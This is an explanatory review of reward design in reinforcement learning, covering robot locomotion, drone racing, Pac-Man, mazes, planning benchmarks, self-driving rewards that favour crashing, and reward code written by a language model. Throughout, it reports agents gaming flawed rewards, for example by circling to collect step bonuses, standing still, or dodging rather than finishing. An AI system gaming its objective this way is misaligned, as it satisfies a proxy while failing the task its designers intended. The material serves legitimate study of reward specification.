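| Terrain | Reward throughout | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of each step | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Slope | 21° | 48° |
| Gap to jump | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit to climb out of | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |
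| Obstacle to walk round | failed | 0.85 m |

The comparison somewhat favours the second design because Rudin and colleagues did no further tuning for the first. It also does not measure the effect of removing the temporary reward, since they did not report a version that kept it. The late reward made training less stable, and changing only the random seed could make a run fail.

Discounting caused another problem because the reward also penalises effort, and with γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its size. So the agent learned to stand still and then run to the target at the last moment. Rudin and colleagues fixed this by penalising the robot for standing still far from the target. With the finished reward, the real ANYmal jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed onto a 0.55-metre box, although the climb needed a motion-capture system to track its position.

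### A penalty of 1 until arrival

Designers can also leave distance out of the reward. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three rewards for a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target quickly and keep it there.

| Formulation | Reward per step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance | After 1,000 steps |
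| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

If an attempt at the minimum-time task runs out of time, the agent receives a penalty and the arm moves to a new starting position, but the target stays the same and the episode continues. For example, with a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that runs out of time three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385. The agent therefore cannot escape the step penalty by failing, which avoids the pit problem from the section on step penalties.

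Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents with each reward on an easy version with a large target and a hard version with a small one. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, and most slowly and variably with the minimum-time reward. After training, the order reversed. The minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it for longer. On the hard version, they also scored higher on the guiding reward than the agents trained with it.

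It is unclear why the guided agents ended up slower, because their reward also favors reaching the target quickly. On each step outside the target, they receive a penalty equal to the distance and miss the reward of 1. Only the minimum-time task required the fingertip to stop, which could explain why the minimum-time agents stayed in the target for longer. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the reward.

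The minimum-time reward works only if the agent reaches the goal often enough before it has learned anything. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal in 20,000 steps and found that this count predicted how well agents learned. They decided that ten times was enough. At that rate, with their settings, about one training batch in eight contains an arrival at the goal.

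The designer can raise the number of hits by changing the time limit on each attempt. A longer limit gives the robot more time to find the goal but can also leave the robot stuck somewhere useless. For one robot arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits, and a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8. Changing the limit does not change the task, because the episode continues until the robot arrives.

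They then trained four real robots from scratch, using camera images and a reward of −1 per step:

- A Franka arm moved its camera close to a bean bag.
- A UR5 arm moved its fingertip to a red target on a screen.
- A Create wheeled robot drove up to a green sticky note.
- A small Vector robot found its charger.

Untrained policies averaged between 11 and 18.8 hits at the chosen time limits, and all four robots learned their tasks in five runs each. Vasan and colleagues reported two to three hours of training. Excluding resets and charging, the steps took at most an hour and a quarter for three of the robots but 4.4 hours for the Vector. On the two arms, they also trained policies with a guiding reward based on how much of the target was in the camera's view and how central it was. The minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than these, a much smaller gain than in simulation. They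 also stayed on the target longer.

### Sparse and dense rewards since 2025

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) tested the wall problem directly in drone racing. They placed obstacles so that a drone had to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it. They compared a progress reward, equal to the reduction in distance to the next gate, with a sparse reward for passing gates and completing laps. The table shows the share of 50 simulated runs in which the drone completed three laps.

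| Track | Progress reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight, clear | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight, with obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex, clear | 98% | 94% |
| Complex, with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On the clear tracks, laps took 11% to 13% longer with the sparse reward. With obstacles, the drones trained on progress never finished a lap. Without a discount, progress adds up to the same total on every route between two gates, so the best policy would still fly round the obstacle. Training therefore probably got stuck in a local optimum, as in the wall example.

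Pasumarti and colleagues trained a drone against an opponent and rewarded it more for passing gates and finishing laps first. It won an average of 91% of its simulated races against drones trained in the other ways, and it was the only one to complete the figure of eight with obstacles in the real world. The researchers suggest that competition made the drones try a wider range of behaviour.

A progress reward can still work if the reward for arriving is large enough. In *AirDreamer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a drone 100 for reaching its goal and 10 for each metre of progress. In one test with a real drone, the goal was 6 metres away behind a C-shaped obstacle. The drone first flew 3 metres in the wrong direction, losing 30 in progress reward, and then found its way out. Liu and colleagues call the reward sparse, but on their 9-metre courses the progress term adds up to 90, almost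 as much as the reward for reaching the goal. They didn't train a version without the progress term.

In difficult simulated maps, their drone succeeded in 59.3% of runs, compared with 54.0% for DepthNav, an earlier system that learned from dense guidance. The gap is small compared with the variation in either result. DepthNav's guidance came from estimated arrival times across the training map, similar to the better potential in the wall example.

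Robot arms have gained more from dense rewards. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to estimate from camera images how much of a task a robot has completed, and used the estimate as a potential. On eight real tasks, such as inserting parts and folding, the average success rate was 95.2%, against 68.0% with a sparse reward. The sparse-reward robots used a different learning algorithm, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. On ten simulated tasks, the success rate was 81.0% with the dense reward and 79.9% with the sparse one, but robots trained with the dense reward needed about 30% fewer attempts to get close to their final success rate.

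When Tan and colleagues removed the potential-based form of the reward, average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, because the robots reached a nearly finished state and stopped there. They had predicted this for a reward equal to the plain increase in progress, which slightly favours staying in a high-scoring state. A robot can then earn more by waiting than by making a last move that might undo earlier work. Jeon's humanoid could use this kind of reward without the problem, perhaps because running has no final step to avoid.

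On long tasks, the cancellation that makes the formula safe also makes partial success hard to learn from. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same total shaping reward as one that never picked it up. They add milestones that let the robot keep credit for earlier progress.

Learned scores can also penalise a necessary detour. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model whose score fell while an expert policy moved away from a door it was about to close, and rose again when the door shut. Agents trained with such scores as a shaping potential solved most of the simulated arm tasks tested, as did agents trained with a hand-written dense reward. Agents trained with a sparse reward solved only some of the tasks, and none of the agents solved the hardest. On an easier problem, turning a crystal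 to a target orientation, *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents given −1 per step and 100 at the goal learned more slowly than agents given a dense reward but reached the same final performance.

These comparisons broadly agree that dense rewards speed up learning when getting closer is the right move. Distance-based rewards fail most clearly when the robot first has to move away from the goal. A sparse reward can match or beat them if the robot succeeds often enough early in training, which is much easier for a drone passing gates than for an arm doing a long task.

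A policy that can already do the task some of the time provides those early successes. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start with a model trained on human demonstrations and improve it on real robots with a reward of −1 per step. A failed attempt also ends the episode, so they add a large penalty for failure. People sometimes step in to correct the robot. A second model learns to predict the number of steps left, which gives feedback on each action. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this training more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

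## Pac-Man, mazes and planning: when an extra reward speeds learning

In the video game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating pellets while ghosts chase them. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2022) measures how much extra rewards speed up learning in a small version of the game with one ghost, which always takes the shortest route to Pac-Man. The agents used Q-learning, with a reward of 10 for eating all the pellets and −10 if the ghost caught them. Some agents also earned a reward for each pellet, and one group earned another 1 for every move they survived. The table shows how often the agents won after different amounts of training, averaged over ten training runs with 100 test games each.

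| Extra reward | 100 episodes | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 0.5% | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 per pellet | 0.1% | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per move survived | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

With no extra reward, the win rate jumped from 0.6% to 89.5% between 1,000 and 1,500 episodes, so the rewards for winning and losing were enough to learn the game, but only slowly. The Q-table has separate entries for every arrangement of Pac-Man, the ghost and the remaining pellets, and an untrained agent almost never clears the maze. Once it does, the value of winning has to spread back through the table from the last pellet to the opening moves. Until then, the agent has little reason to start on a winning route, which probably explains the delay and the sudden jump.

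A pellet reward gives the agent something to learn from within its first few moves. Raising it from 1 to 10 helped further, perhaps because it made pellets worth more risk. If a move will either get the agent a pellet or get it caught, a reward of 1 makes the move worthwhile only when the risk of capture is below 1 in 11. With a reward of 10, the agent should accept any risk below one half, so a beginner that often gets caught will still go after pellets. The pellet rewards mainly affected the speed of learning. By 2,500 episodes, both gave almost the same win rate, about two points above the agents with no extra reward.

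The survival reward almost stopped the agent from learning to win. Zhai and colleagues found that Pac-Man concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and eventually got caught. This resembles the walkers that stand still to collect a survival bonus, and the same algebra applies. JMU's *Project 4*, a course page for the same software, gives a default discount factor of 0.8. If Zhai and colleagues kept that setting, a reward of 1 per move forever is worth 5, and the agent loses what remains of it when the episode ends. The effective reward for winning then falls from 10 to 6, and the effective penalty for getting caught rises from 10 to 15. If the agent could make a move that would either win or lose the game, it would need a 71% chance of winning to justify the risk, up from 50% without the survival reward.

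Winning is still worth more than dodging the ghost forever, so the survival reward probably did not change the best policy. But it interferes with exploration, as Müller and Kudenko described. Every safe move now earns at least 1 and the table's values start at zero, so the first safe move the agent tries looks better than all the untried ones. The default program chooses a random move only 5% of the time, so the agent mostly repeats that move. The win rate was still rising at 2,500 episodes, so these agents might have learned to win eventually.

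### Subgoals that pay only once

The theorem on potential-based shaping identifies rewards that are safe to add but, as Bahrpeyma points out, does not show that they help. Zhai and colleagues looked for conditions under which an extra reward reduces the computation needed to reach a goal. They analysed value iteration, which updates the value of every state at once instead of waiting for the agent to visit it. Each sweep sets a state's value to the largest available sum of the next reward and γ times the next state's value.

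Suppose the environment is deterministic, all values start at zero and the only reward is B at the goal. After one sweep, only the states next to the goal have a positive value. After k sweeps, every state d ≤ k moves from the goal has the value γᵈ⁻¹B. An agent in one of these states can then find the goal by always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value. If the agent starts eight moves away, its starting state first gets a positive value on the eighth sweep.

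A designer can also reward subgoals along the way. In the theory, a subgoal must be one-way, meaning the agent can reach it at most once per episode. Eating a particular pellet, picking up a key and unlocking a door can all meet this condition. If every route to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order, the number of sweeps needed falls to the longest distance between consecutive rewards. In one of Zhai's grids, two subgoals reduce the sweeps from eight to three. The agent still takes the shortest route, because it collects the same subgoals whichever way it goes.

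Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, had already described shaping in similar terms. They define the reward horizon as the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. Their learning algorithm compares every possible plan up to that horizon, so computation grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions and no chance events, there are 65,536 plans of eight moves but only 64 of three. The algorithm also focuses on states that a near-optimal policy is likely to visit, so its learning time does not depend on the total number of states.

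Without the one-way condition, an agent can collect the same reward forever, like Knox's grid agent beside the goal. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, the goal is worth 10 and a subgoal is worth 100, and the agent can collect the subgoal reward again by walking into a wall. With γ = 0.9 and the goal one move away, the subgoal reward would have to be below 1 for the agent to do better by moving to the goal.

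They suggest keeping repeatable rewards small, and cite OpenAI's agents for Dota 2, a team battle game, as an example. The agents received a reward of 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, which can happen only once per tower. The agents received 0.002 for gaining experience and 0.006 for gaining gold, which can both happen many times.

Penalties along the way can also keep an agent from reaching a goal. If the only route to a goal worth 10 passes through a state with a penalty of 10 one move earlier, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the route is worth −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, and the agent will stay away.

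Zhai and colleagues tested one-time rewards in small mazes with Q-learning. In a maze with a single route, agents with extra rewards along the way reached the goal in every test after 36 training episodes, compared with 10% of tests for agents rewarded only at the goal. In a maze with several routes through locked doors, agents that also earned a reward for each key and door succeeded in every test after 120 episodes, compared with 43% for agents without those rewards. Three neural-network methods, including PPO, also learned faster with the extra rewards.

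*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time reward can still change which route the agent prefers. Zhai and colleagues showed this in another maze with locked doors, where the shortest route took 12 steps and passed few doors. Each key or door earned 2. When the goal earned 10, agents settled on a 24-step route that passed more doors. With γ = 0.9, finishing 12 steps earlier adds only about 2.25 to the goal reward's discounted value, while the longer route earned 8 more from keys and doors before discounting. If the designer wants the shortest route, the extra rewards have changed the optimum.

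Raising the goal reward to 1,000 made the earlier finish worth about 225, and the agents then learned the short route. They reached the goal in every test after 150 episodes, but took about 23 steps on average. The average fell to 13 steps only after 1,550 episodes. In this maze, the agents could therefore learn quickly at first and still end up with a short route, as long as training continued after they first learned to reach the goal.

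For mazes with several routes, the theory's guarantee requires much stricter conditions than these results suggest are necessary. With γ = 0.9, subgoals must be at least 22 moves apart, and at that distance the goal reward can be only about 1.1 times the subgoal reward. The doors and keys in the test mazes were much closer together, and the goal reward was 5 or 500 times the subgoal reward, yet the agents learned quickly. The theory also assumes that all subgoals give the same reward and that nothing happens by chance, so it does not strictly cover Pac-Man with its moving ghost.

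### Ruling out half of a maze

A good hint can also save an agent from exploring places it never needs to visit. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, illustrate this with a maze where the agent starts in the middle. An agent without guidance must search nearly the whole maze, while one with a rough idea of each state's value could rule out the half that leads away from the goal.

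They modified UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It plans as if rarely tried actions earned a bonus, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N after N tries. The designer supplies a guess at the best achievable value of each state, written Ṽ, and a factor β that says how far below the truth the guess might be:

true best value ≤ β × Ṽ

The algorithm gives smaller bonuses to actions that lead to states with a low Ṽ. It also caps its estimate of a state's value at β × Ṽ. Unlike in ordinary shaping, the agent does not receive the guess Ṽ as a reward, so it cannot collect it by going in circles. But if β is too small, the cap could make the best route look worse than it is.

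Suppose the agent is at a junction where the best route is worth 0.8. The other route leads to a state worth 0.4, which is also the designer's guess for it. With β = 1.5, the agent's estimate for that state cannot exceed 0.6, so after a few visits the agent stops taking that route and no longer visits the states it can reach only that way. With β = 2.5, the limit is 1, which is too high to rule out the route.

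The accuracy the designer needs therefore depends on how much a wrong choice reduces the value. In this example, a guess that happens to be exact rules out the wrong turning only if β is below 2. In open space, a step away from the goal usually wastes just two moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reduces the value by about 2%, so β would have to be below about 1.02 to rule out the step.

Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, which is the total return the agent loses over T episodes by not following the best policy from the beginning. Without some of the smaller factors, their upper bound on regret has the form

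H × β × Ṽ_max × √(S_remain × A × T) + C × log T

Here H is the number of moves in an episode, Ṽ_max is the largest guess and A is the number of actions. S_remain is the number of states the guess cannot rule out. C depends on the task and the quality of the guess, but not on the number of episodes. Without guidance, the total number of states would replace S_remain under the square root, and another factor of H would replace β × Ṽ_max.

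According to the first term, halving the number of remaining states halves the number of episodes needed to reduce the average loss per episode to a given level. Doubling β quadruples the number of episodes needed, so a less accurate guess requires more episodes even if it rules out the same states.

They tested the algorithm in an open grid, a corridor with the goal at the far end, and a double corridor with the start in the middle. They produced imperfect guesses by multiplying the true values by random factors, using β values of 1.5 and 1.9. Agents that used the guess for both the bonus and the limit generally learned fastest. The limit alone usually helped more than the smaller bonuses alone. These results suggest that the guess can be less accurate in practice than the strictest reading of the theory implies.

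The benefit was much larger in the double corridor, where half of the maze does not lead to the goal, than in the single corridor, where all exploration goes the same way and an agent without guidance wastes little time. Very inaccurate guesses slowed learning, especially in the corridors, where there are few routes to the goal. The designer does not have to know β in advance, because agents that tried several values during training did about as well as those given the right one, except when β was large.

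*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) extends this analysis to a version of Q-learning with potential-based shaping. It bounds how often the agent tries actions that are far worse than the second-best choice. The regret bound for actions that the potential cannot rule out is the same as without shaping.

Guidance may be of little use if the agent cannot find its first success. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyzes a task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. If both are 10, learning from the task reward alone takes at least 1,023 episodes on average. An exploration bonus reduces this to 220, and adding a shaping reward that the agent learns from its own successes reduces it to at most 22. The learned reward helps the agent repeat a success, but the agent needs the exploration bonus to help it reach the first one.

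### Planning problems where shaping made little difference

Planning problems seem well suited to shaping because they usually have several subgoals, such as putting each block in its correct place. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) compared nine training signals on problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They trained three times with each signal, using PPO with the same network and settings throughout. The table shows the average share of problems solved for seven of the signals.

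| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Number of subgoals met at the end | 40.4% |
| The same, with a step penalty | 39.1% |
| Change in the number of subgoals met | 39.5% |
| The same, with a step penalty | 38.6% |
| End reward plus potential-based shaping | 41.6% |
| Reward only for a new highest number of subgoals | 32.6% |
| Change divided by the current number of subgoals | 28.1% |

Potential-based shaping used standard estimates of the distance to the goal as its potential. Agents trained with it solved only 1.2 percentage points more problems than agents trained on the end reward alone, a small difference for three runs. The gain was about 7 points on block stacking and 4 on planetary rover problems, but the shaped agents did slightly worse on some other problem types. They also often produced much longer plans.

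The worst reward in the table lets an agent gain reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing a subgoal. Going from one subgoal to two earns (2 − 1)/1 = 1, while going back from two to one loses only 1/2, so each cycle gains 0.5. This is like the bicycle that rode in circles. The reward for reaching a new highest number of subgoals avoids this loop but does not penalize undoing a subgoal.

Shaping could add less here than in Pac-Man because the end reward already reflected partial success. An agent that finished with four of five subgoals earned 4. In Pac-Man without pellet rewards, the penalty for losing was 10 whether the agent had eaten one pellet or all but one.

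Without a discount, three of the planning rewards have the same exact policy gradient: the end reward alone, the end reward with potential-based shaping, and the change in the number of subgoals. This is because the changes in the number of subgoals telescope, as potentials do. PPO works from estimates, so its results can still differ, but it is not surprising that the three rewards performed about equally well.

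Some subgoals may also have to be undone. A pellet stays eaten, but an agent may have to lift a correctly placed block to move the one underneath. A reward for the change in the number of subgoals achieved then penalizes a necessary move, much as distance rewards penalize a robot for going around a wall.

Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) had more success with estimates from planning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, they used the estimates as dense rewards and found that agents learned from fewer samples than with a sparse reward. The agents learned state values as corrections to these estimates, so the estimates served as a first guess. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests that a potential should help agents that learn this way. PPO uses its value estimates only to judge the actions of a separate policy, so a good first guess may help it less.

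Comparing results at only one point in training could also miss a benefit. In Pac-Man, the gap between an extra reward of 10 per pellet and no extra reward was 93 points after 1,000 episodes but 2 points after 2,500. The planning results were measured only after ten training passes through the problems. Shuhailo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of planning problem, and they plan to test other learning methods.

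### Conditions for faster learning

Methods such as PPO begin by acting more or less at random, so they learn most easily when random behaviour reveals which actions are better. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tested this on 155 deterministic tasks from Atari and other common benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always picking the action with the highest Q-value under a policy that chooses every action at random. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

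This helps explain why pellet rewards work. A player who moves at random is more likely to eat a pellet when close to one, so moving towards pellets has a higher Q-value even before the agent has learned anything. A fixed potential cannot change the ranking of actions, because it shifts all Q-values in a state equally, even for a random policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also cover tasks in which an agent has to look several moves ahead before random play becomes informative. Their effective horizon combines the number of moves the agent must look ahead with the number of random trials needed to compare the results. Unlike the earlier theories they examined, it could predict the effects of reward shaping.

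The theories and the experiments in mazes and Pac-Man suggest similar conditions under which extra rewards speed learning. An untrained agent should be able to reach the first extra reward within a few moves, and each later reward should be a short distance from the last. The rewards should lead towards the goal, and the agent should not be able to collect them repeatedly. The benefit is largest when the agent would otherwise spend a long time exploring states it does not need to visit, as in the double corridor. It is smaller when the task reward already gives credit for partial success.

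## Driving rewards that prefer a crash, and how designers arrive at them

A designer can check a reward for faults before training by calculating the return it gives to behaviour that people can easily rank. Knox and colleagues did this for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving, most from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and reconstructed ten of the rewards in full, usually by writing to the authors.

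At least 13 of the 19 rewards included shaping. Some gave the car a bonus for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Others penalised it for leaving the centre of the lane, turning the wheel or changing lanes. The behaviour these terms encourage often goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian is acting unpredictably.

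### Crashing or staying parked

The simplest test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second. Nine of the ten reconstructed rewards allow this comparison, and seven of them give the crash a higher return. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.)

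One of these rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator released in 2017. It has five terms:

- 1 for each metre of progress along the shortest route
- 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and the reverse for speed lost
- −0.00002 for a collision that destroys the car, and less for smaller damage
- −2 if the car is entirely on the pavement, and less if it overlaps it
- −2 if the car is entirely in the wrong lane, and less if it overlaps it

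Suppose the route is 1 kilometre long and the car swerves into the wrong lane and crashes at 60 km/h after 500 metres. Its return is 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car and 1,003 for a car that arrives safely. The weight on damage would have to be about 25 million times larger to reduce the crash's return to zero. These figures ignore discounting, but with γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second, the crash would still return about 160.

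Arriving safely earns the most reward, so a skilled driver has no reason to crash unless the road is blocked. Suppose a fallen tree lies across the only route, 500 metres from the start. A car that stops 5 metres short earns 495, because braking cancels the reward for speeding up. A car that hits the tree at 60 km/h earns about 503 up to the moment of impact, so the best policy is to hit it.

A collision penalty that looks large can still be too small. CIRL, another of the seven systems, had a penalty of 100 for hitting a vehicle. But it also added the car's speed in km/h to the reward ten times a second, so driving at 60 km/h for two time steps was enough to offset the penalty.

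### Kilometres per collision

Two rewards passed the first test, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they would accept. Suppose a car that sets out arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

parked return = p × safe return + (1 − p) × crash return

Rearranging this gives the number of safe trips per crash at that point:

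p/(1 − p) = (parked return − crash return)/(safe return − parked return)

Isele and colleagues published one of the two rewards in 2018, for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A safe crossing takes about 4 seconds and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until time runs out at 20 seconds returns −1. A crash therefore returns 9.1 less than waiting, and a safe crossing returns 1.8 more, so about five safe crossings make up for one crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving earns more than waiting as long as the car travels more than about 0.11 kilometres per collision.

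The step penalty accounts for about half of this leniency. Without it, waiting would return 0, a safe crossing 1 and a crash −10, so the car would need ten safe crossings per crash to justify setting out. The same effect made jumping into a pit attractive in the earlier example, except that here the penalty makes waiting worse.

The other reward, from LeTS-Drive, has a collision penalty of more than 2,000 at the car's average speed. But a parked car loses 120 before time runs out, so the indifference point is still only 1.02 kilometres per collision. By a rough estimate from police-reported accidents, a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives about 2,000 times that far per crash. Intersections are more dangerous than most roads, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Isele's reward, but the added danger can hardly explain a gap this large.

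Isele's reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 to make driving better than waiting only for a car at least as safe as that drunk teenager, who drives about 2,000 kilometres per collision. But a car that crashes once in 1,000 crossings would then average about −179 per crossing, far below the −1 for waiting, so a car early in training would probably get stuck in the local optimum of staying parked.

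Knox and colleagues suggest that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They can also begin training with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The small penalty is then temporary shaping, and the final reward still describes the task correctly.

### Why a mixed reward hides the fault

Eight of the ten reconstructed rewards included shaping. None of the eight papers described the shaping separately from the task reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy. Only two acknowledged that they used shaping. One of these, on the racing game, also noted that shaping made the car always try to stay in the middle of the track, so it didn't take the best line.

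Without a separate task reward, a designer can mistake a changed optimum for progress. Suppose a car trained on the CARLA reward first learns to drive 100 metres and stop safely, and later learns to drive 500 metres and crash. Its return rises from 100 to 501, so the learning curve seems to show improvement, although most people would say the car has become worse.

Conversely, readers can't tell from the crash rate alone why a trained car crashes often. Either the algorithm failed to find the best policy, or the best policy for that reward involves crashing. Comparing the car's return with the return for safe driving would help tell these apart, but only three of the eight papers reported return.

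### Trial and error

Researchers from eight of the projects told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had repeatedly trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the reward until the behaviour looked right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports the same practice outside driving. In its survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

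They studied the consequences in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it becomes hungry again on any step when it does not eat. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

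In the first experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards using Q-learning with different discount factors and learning rates. Rewards that worked well with one setting often did not work well with another. The correlation between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because each result averages only ten runs, but the largest differences held up in 1,000 further runs. For example, one reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it scored roughly 94,000 in total over training with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99.

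In the second experiment, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the score itself, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

Many participants also overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one algorithm at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on each person's rewards using three standard algorithms. They counted a person as overfitting if an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with any of them. By this measure, 15 of 22 people (68%) overfitted. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, then submitted one that scored 1,031 with it. The measure is strict, since a reward could suit the participant's own algorithm and still count as overfitted. But researchers often use one reward to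 compare several algorithms, and a reward tuned to one of them makes the comparison unfair.

A more serious problem was that 16 of the 30 submitted rewards (53%) failed when the food and water were as far apart as possible. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each reward directly, so the failures occurred because the rewards had changed which policy was optimal, not because of exploration or a poor algorithm. With the food and water close together, 83% of the rewards were correct, so a designer who tested only that layout could easily have missed the fault.

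### Scoring states without adding up

The main cause seems to have been that 83% of participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a matching score. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking sounds sensible.

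Adding up the rewards shows why. In the smaller grid, the food and water can be nine steps apart. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 per step. If it goes to the food, it earns 0.3 on each of nine steps, then 1 on each of about ten steps before it gets thirsty, then loses 1 on each of the nine steps back. That is 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. The true figure is lower, because the agent may get thirsty on the way to the food.

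Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing this did not always help. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent stay at the water, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state and failed in the hardest layout. Knox and Stone had found a similar habit among people who trained agents by pressing reward keys, but the participants in this study knew how reinforcement learning works.

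### A score for rewards

Designers can avoid some of this trial and error by checking a reward against human preferences before they train an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of drives into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of outcomes, and the program checks which outcome in each pair has the higher return. If there are no ties, the score is

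(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree)/total pairs

Like people, the CARLA reward ranks a safe trip above both a crash and staying parked, but unlike people, it ranks the crash above staying parked. With two agreements and one disagreement, its score on these three pairs is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if all the outcomes share the same starting conditions. The score counts every disagreement equally, so it depends on which pairs the person ranks and doesn't measure how serious a mistake is.

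In a study of 11 practitioners using Hungry-Thirsty, people were 41% more likely to choose a reward that trained a good agent when they had access to the score. Muslimani, Du and colleagues then tested a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), in which 11 practitioners set the weights of eight reward terms for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns for 15 pairs of example landings, and six people also saw the score.

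Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and their results varied widely, so the true benefit could be much smaller. People with the score also reported a 30% lower workload but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

### Rewards written by language models

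A language model can write reward code from a task description, but it can make similar mistakes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this mainly with Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote rewards for training PPO agents in small grid worlds. In one task, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

The most damaging mistake was to give a small reward so often that it outweighed the reward for completing the task. One reward function for DoorKey added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves forward on four steps out of five and never finishes earns a discounted return of about 1.6, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

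Other rewards were based on a misreading of the program's interface, for example treating the command to turn left as a direction of travel. In a few cases the extra rewards were too small to guide the agent.

The researchers then had the model repair its own rewards. They trained an agent for 500 episodes and checked its results. If the average shaped return was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the program warned the model that the agent might be collecting extra reward without doing the task. If both numbers were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. The model could revise the reward up to three times before full training. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

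| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After repair | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

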